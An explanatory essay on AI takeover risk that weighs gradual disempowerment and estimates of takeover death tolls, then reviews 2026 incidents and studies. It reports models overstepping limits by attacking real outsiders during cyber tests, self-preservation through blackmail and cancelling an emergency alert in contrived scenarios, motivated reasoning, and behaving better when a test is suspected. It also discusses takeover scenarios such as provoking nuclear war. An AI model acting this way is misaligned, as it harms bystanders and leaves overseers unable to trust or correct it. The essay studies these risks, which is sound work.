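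Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out orders. This gives rulers a reason to educate people and listen to them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens' consent much less. It might run efficiently and continue to hold elections, even though citizens no longer had a real part in its decisions. Oil states are a partial precedent, since rulers funded by oil depend less on taxpayers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so citizens don't always lose influence when a government depends less on their taxes.

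Culture has so far depended on human minds to create and pass on ideas. AIs can now write articles and music, argue about politics and act as companions. Ideas could spread because machines promote them or because they exploit human weaknesses, whether or not they benefit people. People might even become content to have less influence.

If only one of these changes happened, people could use their remaining influence to repair the damage. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think the changes would instead reinforce one another. Companies that profited from automation would spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would help them automate more. A parliament that wanted to protect human jobs would face richer opponents, voters who got their news from AI, and foreign rivals that had already automated.

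People might live comfortably through all of this, but they would depend on institutions that had little reason to keep feeding them.

### Would people lose their influence?

The main economic objection is that people can own things even if nobody will pay them to work. The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages would end but finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing, because a small fraction of humans would still own capital. That capital would bring in a large income, and superhuman AIs could invest it for them. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual disempowerment* expected shareholders to receive most of the profits of AI-run companies. Shareholders today often make money from companies whose work they know little about.

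This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would become poor, but people's incomes can rise while their influence falls. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and their holdings grow by 20% a year after paying for what they consume. AIs, or companies that serve no human owner, hold the other 10% and reinvest more, so their holdings grow by 30% a year. After fifty years, people are about 9,100 times richer, but their share of capital has fallen to 14%. They could buy almost anything that machines made, but they could be outbid for land and energy.

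The growth rates are invented, and the gap would not open if the law let only humans own capital. Owners would also have to understand what their AIs were doing well enough to give them new instructions. If all of this held, the few people with large fortunes might keep control while everyone else lost it. The commenter on LessWrong was unsure when the process in the paper would count as human disempowerment and when it would merely concentrate power. Rule by a few thousand shareholders might be terrible, but humans would still be in charge, and everyone else might have a better chance of overthrowing the shareholders than of overthrowing superintelligent machines.

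People could also ask AIs for advice. If trustworthy AI advisers warned that a plan would end in total disempowerment, voters and governments could choose another. That works for mistakes that one government can correct alone. It works less well in a race between countries. Two countries could both receive excellent advice that racing would end badly and still race because neither trusted the other to stop.

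In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly that people would notice what was happening and fight about it. The paper criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption slowly build up until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, new laws and refusal to use AI. In Jedlička's view, they treat technology as the main force and people as likely to offer little opposition as their society moves toward disaster.

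People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail may withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise produce political movements and conflicts before AI takes control of anything. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity" and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the approach of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

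The historical record on corrective action is mixed. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that people have avoided cloning humans largely for ethical reasons. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention in the late 1960s, and climate change is still getting worse.

Jedlička gives good reasons not to expect a smooth, unopposed decline. Levin also expects people to fight back, and so doubts that rapid industrial growth would kill them while they stood by (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*). But resistance often depends on the same human roles that AI would take over. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still rely on them. Opposition would therefore be most effective early, when the danger was least obvious. Late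 opposition might turn a peaceful loss of control into a violent one.

### Does it matter whether anyone survives?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt thinks most people should probably act much the same about AI whether they believe a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone, since any survivors would be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good. Levin disagrees about the likely number of deaths but agrees on this point.

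Soares reaches a similar conclusion by giving more weight to the distant future. He wrote in the 2023 discussion that whether people got some small future or none "doesn't much matter" compared with losing the chance to fill the universe with good lives. Christiano also cared about more than survival, but thought a large risk of billions of deaths was unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. In the same discussion, Greenblatt endorsed another reader's summary that a takeover is "obviously really bad and scary" whether or not it kills everyone.

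Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter thought that falsely telling people they would almost certainly die would frighten them into supporting something that mattered more to the speaker than to them. Climate activists, in the commenter's view, likewise should not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

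Soares denied being misleading, saying that all the plausible futures seemed to involve something Soares would call death. Soares also guessed that people who say they care mainly about their own families would change their minds if they thought about it more. The first reply is a fair defence of Soares's honesty, but the second does not answer the objection, because people need accurate warnings to act on the values they have now.

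Whether the distinction matters depends on the decision. It matters, for example, to a government deciding whether to store masks and two years' food. These stores could save many lives if an AI released a disease and failed to take over, or if it took over and left survivors. Greenblatt notes that measures that cannot prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. But masks would be useless if the oceans were boiling. If 90% of AI disasters killed everyone, the stores could help in at most 10% of them. If 25% did, the stores could help in up to 75%, which could make the same purchase up to 7.5 times as valuable.

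The distinction can change which choice is best in a negotiation. Suppose an AI offers to leave people alone on Earth if they surrender, and they have a 20% chance of winning if they fight. They trust the offer and value keeping control at 100, surviving without control at 50 and extinction at 0. The table shows the average value of each choice.

| Choice | If the AI would kill everyone after winning | If the AI would spare people anyway |
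|---|---|---|
| Surrender | 50 | 50 |
| Fight | 20 | 60 |

They should surrender in the first case and fight in the second, because a promise to spare them is worth nothing if the AI would spare them anyway. Somebody who valued survival without control at only 5 would fight in both cases. The numbers don't include deaths during the fighting, which would make surrender more attractive.

Public warnings should also distinguish loss of control from extinction. A campaigner who thinks a takeover would have a one in four chance of killing everyone could say that it would permanently remove human control and might kill us all. Saying that it will kill everyone would misinform people who would accept a loss of power but not their children's deaths. It could also lead people to watch for an attack and miss a slow loss of influence. Experts can blur the outcomes too. Amadori and colleagues list Amodei's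 10–25% among estimates of extinction through loss of control, while noting that it also covers deliberate misuse.

The case for preventing an AI takeover usually doesn't depend on whether it would kill everyone. Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of a takeover from 20% to 10%. If a takeover had a 90% chance of killing everyone, the measure would save about 750 million lives on average. If that chance were 10%, it would save about 83 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Either number would justify an enormous effort, even without counting the survivors' loss of control or people who might live later.

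An exception is a long delay, if someone counts only the lives of people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI could prevent all those deaths, a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would allow 60 million deaths but still be worthwhile, whether or not a takeover would probably kill everyone. A ten-year delay would allow 600 million deaths and be worthwhile only if a takeover would probably kill everyone. For someone who also counts the future that people would lose under AI rule, even the ten-year delay could be worthwhile in both cases.

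## How many people would die if AI took over

Greenblatt estimated in notes from 2025 that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity on average. Levin's estimate, in a 2026 reply, was 89%. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, so every probability in both estimates is a personal judgement, and Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort". The notes are still useful because they break the question into parts, so a reader who disagrees with one part can change it and recalculate the total.

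### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Greenblatt uses an unusual definition of death that includes having one's mind copied or rewired without consent, if the person would object after thinking it over. Uploaded people who would accept living that way count as alive. Extinction means everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Under this definition, humanity could avoid extinction by surviving only as software.

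The largest cause of death in the Redwood Research notes is industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because somebody compensates them. About 20% of the time that motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to acting on such a minor aim. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

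85% × 80% = 68%,

or roughly 70%. Greenblatt then makes two small adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and this would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might also not want rapid growth. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

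The second cause is an AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them. It might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably not keep such a specific interest in the people alive now.

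Finally, AIs might kill people to win power or keep it. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would probably kill more, and failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs would add to the toll. But an AI might want to keep human allies for a while, which would be a reason to kill fewer people.

| Cause | Chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction | Average share of humanity killed |
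|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |

The figures in the last row apply only if expansion does not cause extinction. Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%, but this counts some futures twice. If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 85% × 96% × 95%, or about 78%, so the chance of extinction is about 22%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%.

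In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. The average share killed is therefore

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

Greenblatt doesn't show how the 35% was calculated, but the other figures give nearly the same number. They imply that if extinction doesn't happen, expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover kills about 21%. Assuming that hostile AIs kill another 3% and that the three causes act independently, about 64% of people survive (84% × 79% × 97%) and 36% die.

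### What happens when the inputs change

This estimate depends far more on the chance that an AI has some motive to keep people alive than on anything else. Greenblatt gives a 15% chance that the AIs have no such motive and a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone. The match suggests a simplified model in which expansion causes extinction if and only if the motive is missing. Greenblatt doesn't state this model, but it makes the estimate easy to vary.

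Let *s* be the chance of some motive to keep people alive. With the other two causes unchanged,

P(extinction) = 1 − (*s* × 0.96 × 0.95).

The next table also assumes that 36% of people die on average when extinction doesn't happen.

| Chance of some motive, *s* | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 71% |
| 35% | 68% | 80% |
| 15% | 86% | 91% |
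| 10% | 91% | 94% |

The last two rows come from a reader of the Redwood Research notes who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but could not put *s* above 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to an AI's own preferences, 1% to trade with humans who had solved alignment in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% to aliens. Changing this one input brings Greenblatt's estimate close to MIRI's.

The reader's argument for the low figure builds on MIRI's view that lasting care is hard to instil. If training had gone well enough to produce such care, the AI would probably not have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that training went badly. But a takeover is weak evidence about whether care arose by accident, and giving a figure of 1% requires a lot of confidence about minds that nobody has built.

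Greenblatt later estimated the two sources of this motive separately in a comment under the Redwood Research notes. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for people's own sake to spend one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade with aliens or other distant parties would give AIs reason to spend that much, provided that the AIs cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%.

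AI kindness and trade with distant buyers are not independent reasons to expect human survival. Greenblatt agreed that if humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, we should expect less kindness from both AIs and distant buyers. More importantly, if trade is given no weight, the simplified model puts the chance of survival at 35%, which makes extinction about twice as likely as survival. Greenblatt's comparatively hopeful result therefore depends largely on payment from parties whose existence nobody has confirmed.

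Another commenter doubted that such buyers would want what people want. Some might pay for humanity to live freely around its own star, but others might prefer a frozen copy or want to keep people in a zoo. An AI that didn't yet know which buyers existed could store everyone's minds and decide later what to do with them. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider nearly as bad as death. That is reasonable if most buyers want to help people, but a buyer who wants to collect them might offer more.

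In the same discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of people to 35%. He also raised his estimate for something "effectively like extinction" to 25%, partly because it was unclear what should count. If that 25% refers to expansion alone, as the earlier 15% did, the total chance of extinction rises to about 32% and the average share of people killed rises to about 56%.

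Deaths during the takeover affect the total less. If the takeover killed 50% of people on average instead of 25%, with the same 5% chance of extinction, the total would rise from 50% to about 67%. Reducing *s* to 15% would raise the total to 91%.

### Levin's estimate

Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. The estimate has three branches:

- 29% for extinction, or a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions without any power;
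- 8% for superintelligence killing more than 1% but less than 99% of people;
- 63% for it killing less than 1%.

These probabilities cover all futures, including those without an AI takeover. Levin's separate 89% figure is the expected share of people killed if AI takes over.

Levin doesn't explain how the 89% follows from the three branches. One reconstruction treats the first two as takeovers and the third as no takeover. The chance of a takeover is then 29% + 8%, or 37%. If nearly everyone dies in the first branch and half of humanity dies in the second, the average share killed in a takeover is

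(29% × 1 + 8% × 0.5) ÷ 37% ≈ 89%.

The match suggests that Levin calculated it roughly this way. If so, the 89% depends on the assumption that every takeover would kill many people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last branch were instead takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the chance of a takeover would be 47%, and the average share killed would fall to about 70%.

On the same reconstruction, a takeover has a 78% chance of ending in Levin's first branch, compared with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction. Some of this gap comes from different definitions. If an AI killed eight billion people and kept a thousand in a zoo, Levin would put that future in the first branch, but Greenblatt would not call it extinction. The averages are easier to compare, and they still differ by almost 40 percentage points.

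Levin expects 89% of people to die, and observes that this is "arithmetically closer" to the view of Soares and Yudkowsky but "geometrically closer" to Greenblatt's. The geometric comparison makes sense if it is applied to the share of people who survive. Levin expects 11% to survive and Greenblatt expects 50%, about four and a half times as many. If Soares and Yudkowsky expect fewer than 1% to survive, Levin's figure is more than eleven times theirs.

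An average also gives little information about which death tolls are likely. Greenblatt's 50% could mean that half of humanity dies in every takeover, or that everyone dies in half of takeovers and nobody dies in the rest. Greenblatt expects something in between. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote in September 2026 that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. Greenblatt and Levin could both agree with that. An earlier comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%, which also leaves open how many people would survive.

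### Are half-way death tolls likely?

Other forecasters have put much more weight than Levin on disasters that leave many survivors. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which counted an AI disaster as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance and extinction a 3% chance. The medians for superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term political questions, were 2% and 0.4%. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that both groups expected about three quarters or more of such catastrophes to leave survivors.

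The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The community's estimate was 57% with 230 forecasters, with a range from 24% to 88%, and later fell to 30% with 309 forecasters. Such a large change suggests that few of these forecasters have a firm basis for their answers. Many of the catastrophes they had in mind may also not be takeovers.

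Levin gives four reasons to expect the extremes.

**Humans would fight back.** People who saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans would resist desperately. They might win before the AI became too strong. If not, Levin expects the AI to exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions would die merely as a side effect only if the AI cared enough about humans to take power gently, perhaps at some disadvantage to itself, but not enough to stop its factories from killing them. Levin thinks few AIs would have this level of concern.

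An AI that cared about nobody might still take power with little violence if that were the easiest way to win. Greenblatt argues that in *AI 2027*, a well-known story about a race to build superintelligence, killing people early would only have provoked a stronger response while the AI was quietly gaining power, and killing them at the end would hardly have affected its chances. Resistance would also give an AI a reason to disarm people, but that may require far fewer deaths than exterminating them. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30%.

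If AI depended on human workers, as AI Impacts described, it would have another reason to kill fewer people. This reason would matter most early in a takeover, when human resistance would be strongest.

Greenblatt also points out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Several commenters under the Redwood Research notes objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI does not. Greenblatt answered that rulers who get their income from minerals need few citizens either, but another commenter noted that such rulers still have to sell their minerals abroad, and a massacre can bring sanctions. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have more to fear from a counterattack, and might release a virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Coups show that power can be seized without mass killing, but they are weak evidence about what an AI would do once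 it no longer needed people.

**Defences fail suddenly.** Levin compares humanity to a system that copes with damage until it breaks. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but once they are overwhelmed and drug factories close, deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses, and then massacres may follow. If armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains all failed, people would be far more vulnerable to engineered diseases or self-replicating machines.

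If the systems that protect people failed suddenly, deaths would probably rise steeply, but not necessarily to the point of extinction. Suppose a disease kills 2% of patients who get hospital care and 25% of those who don't. If the hospitals failed, deaths would rise more than twelvefold, but three quarters of patients would still survive. Similarly, a defeated army can no longer protect anyone, but whether the victor then kills people depends on what the victor wants. Sudden failure would lead to extinction if the AI had both the means and a reason to keep killing.

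Levin argues that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, and compares it to an airliner accident. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Levin says that among those that kill someone, roughly half kill everyone aboard and only a small minority kill about 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers.

American records support the first claim. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, counted 568 airline accidents between 1983 and 2000 in *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001). Only 71 of them, or 12.5%, killed anyone aboard, and 95.7% of the people involved survived.

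The second claim is less certain. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives the results for 35 serious crashes between 1983 and 2017, all of which involved fire, a destroyed or badly damaged aircraft, and at least one death or serious injury.

| Share of people aboard who survived | Number of crashes |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 |
| 81–99% | 6 |
| 61–80% | 3 |
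| 41–60% | 1 |
| 21–40% | 1 |
| 1–20% | 5 |
| Nobody | 9 |

Nine of the 25 fatal crashes (36%) killed everyone aboard. The data exclude fatal accidents without fire, so they can't show whether "roughly half" is right for all airliners. They do support Levin's point that few crashes kill about half the people aboard.

But Levin's middle branch covers every death toll between 1% and 99%, a much wider range than "about half". Sixteen of the 25 crashes with deaths (64%) fall in that range, whereas Levin puts only about 22% of takeovers there, on the reconstruction above. The crash figures therefore support the idea that tolls near half are less common than tolls closer to either extreme, but not that tolls between 1% and 99% are as unlikely as Levin estimates.

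The comparison also puts all of humanity on one plane. That fits a threat such as boiling oceans, which would affect everyone at once. Levin notes that electronics can survive in many climates that would kill people, so an AI reshaping the planet could easily make it unlivable. War and disease affect places differently, so they are more like thousands of planes having separate accidents. Even if each accident killed either everyone aboard or nobody, the total death toll could fall anywhere between those extremes.

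Levin adds that humans destroyed one city centre at Hiroshima and within a few decades could destroy tens of thousands. A superintelligence might likewise become able to kill humanity many times over. That much power would make a half-finished extermination unlikely, but it would also make it easier to take over with almost no deaths. Intermediate death tolls therefore seem less likely from an AI that can do almost anything than from one that can barely win.

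Death tolls in past wars do not fall into two separate clusters. By one forum user's figures, a war with ten times as many battle deaths as another is only about 2.5% as likely. The user applied this ratio to another participant's estimate of a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, which implied an impossible 239% chance of losing at least 10% of humanity. The other participant replied that superintelligence would kill either everyone or nobody, so the pattern of wars did not apply. The impossible result means that the 6% estimate and the assumption that AI disasters resemble wars cannot both be right, but it does not show which is wrong.

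**AI may act irrationally.** Levin thinks many analyses wrongly assume that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people. Levin says that when current systems defy humans, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A later system might make a discovery that upset its whole understanding of the world and then try to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

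Such irrational behaviour would make it unsafe to assume that AIs would spare people because doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt already allows for a milder form of this problem, in which AIs care slightly about people but never act on it. But killing everyone would require long and careful work, especially once the survivors had scattered. An AI confused enough to attack at the wrong time could also stop too soon, damage its own power supply or let people shut it down. Irrationality may therefore make an attack more likely but less likely to kill everyone.

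An AI takeover could plausibly kill about a billion people, rather than nearly everyone, in several ways. In an older forum exchange, a reader doubted that there were good stories for a toll of this size. A respondent suggested a war with weapons of mass destruction, an AI that slaughtered a population to make its rule slightly safer, and severe environmental damage from competing AIs. The respondent guessed that such disasters would typically kill around a billion people, though some would kill far fewer or far more. For comparison, the Second World War killed a share of humanity equal to about 300 million people today.

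Nuclear war is one way this could happen during a successful takeover. One commenter imagined an AI using faked messages to start a nuclear war as soon as it had just enough robots and factories to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with fewer than a billion deaths at first, and saw no strong reason to expect a nuclear winter to kill far more. Even if the more pessimistic climate modellers are right and more than five billion people die, about three billion would be left, and their fate would then depend on the AI's goals.

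## What present AI systems show about care for people

The fate of anyone who survived an AI takeover would depend on whether the AI gave any weight to their interests. Nobody can test a superintelligence for this, but researchers can give today's models tasks that conflict with people's interests and see whether the models carry them out anyway. In 2026 some models also attacked real outsiders during security tests, which provided unplanned evidence.

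### An attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can hack. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

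During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the targets were real. If the model attacked them only because it mistook them for characters, correcting that mistake should have stopped the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. For each number of statements they tried, they ran the model 25 times from the edited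 summary, for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet.

Even with all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. The researchers also asked the model directly about its situation. Once the summary contained about four of the statements, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding more statements made these answers more frequent but did not change what the model did.

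A direct order affected Mythos 5 more than facts about its victim did. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This looks more like obedience than care, and obedience would not protect people from an AI that had already taken power and no longer followed their instructions.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid reason the researchers identified favoured continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning", in which a model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task. Levin warns that a rogue AI might act irrationally, and this behaviour fits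 that warning better than it fits a picture of calm calculation.

### Eight models compared

Järviniemi and colleagues next ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. The last column of the table lists the main kind of reason each model gave when it did not try this.

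| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
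| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did, but OpenAI's newer models attacked more than its older ones. UK AISI had already reported this increase for GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-5.5's record of no attacks is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave up when it met practical obstacles that a more capable model might have overcome. The attack figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

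The models' suspicions make both trends harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results on its screen were fabricated. Attacking does not show disregard for people if the model has correctly concluded that nobody is there. The newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at recognising a test.

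The refusals are ambiguous too, because "out of scope or harmful" combines two reasons, and only harm concerns the victim. A model that refuses an attack because the rules forbid it might comply if the rules changed.

### Four earlier break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning about whether the harm was real.

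The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped at once. In most reruns the same model kept attacking, so the fact that it stopped is only weak evidence of concern for its target. Anthropic has looked less closely at the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

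Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which could recognise a real system but rarely did so while working on a task that required attacking one. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from its incident individually, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

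The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, this time with stronger signs that the internet was real. It wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, much as before.

When Mythos 5 was told flatly that the server was live on the public internet, no run continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This is some of the better evidence that Mythos 5 gives some weight to real people, or to rules that protect them. A wholly indifferent model would have had no reason to change course, unless it concluded that a real server could not be part of the exercise.

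AISI's 16 statements did not have this effect, perhaps because they were in a summary of an attack already under way, while Anthropic put its statement immediately before a decision. Timing did matter in another Anthropic test. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% after the model had taken three more turns. A restraint that weakens this quickly would do little to protect people living under an AI for centuries.

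Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's rate for Mythos 5.1 was one hundredth of Anthropic's. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither rate is a fixed measure of how much the model cares about people.

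Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they were doing. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. But a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI, Meta and Google reported incidents of their own in 2026. In the largest, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt and two colleagues investigated the break-in for Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored their test. Again, they misbehaved in pursuit of a task, and there was no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone.

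### Tests with lives at stake

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals at fictional companies, then put those goals or the models' own future at risk. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with lethal conditions. The model can cancel the emergency alert that would bring help, and most of the models did so in at least some runs.

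Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was highly contrived. It gave the model a strong reason to let one particular person die and few other ways to protect its goal. Such an artificial story may also have prompted models to act out a familiar plot. But suspecting a test seems to have made at least one model behave better. In a related blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

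Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how much models value lives in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving some number of people in one country or another. They then looked for a set of values that would best explain the answers. Each outcome has an average value *μ* and some random variation *σ*, and the chance that a model prefers the first outcome to the second is

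P(first over second) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap is as large as the combined variation, it chooses the better one about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, so a single set of values described their answers better. In the values inferred from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

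These values are unfair, but they still show some concern for people. Even if GPT-4o valued an American life at only a tenth of a Japanese one, that would be far more than the billionth or so that might be enough if an AI could spare people with almost no loss to its other goals. However, a model loses nothing by answering a question, and it has to choose even if it has no settled preference. A small but consistent lean in its choices can look like a large difference in value. Mythos 5 said that an attack would harm a real person and then continued it, so a model's answers may reveal little about what it will do.

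### Whether training can produce lasting care

Some training improves behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although advising someone differs from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

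A more obvious method, training a model directly on cases like those in the test, worked less well. It improved the model's score on the test but not on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test could have wrongly concluded that the model's values had changed, when it had learned something narrower.

The September assessment gives another reason for optimism. Anthropic found that biased reasoning decreased on a test kept out of training when it added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for successful behaviour. Biased reasoning had also generally declined from one released model to the next, though Anthropic could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

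Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some methods can generalise well while most do not. But no training exercise would have reproduced the situation of an AI with power over everyone, so people would be relying on its training to generalise well.

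Reinforcement learning might also weaken whatever concern for people a model already had. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

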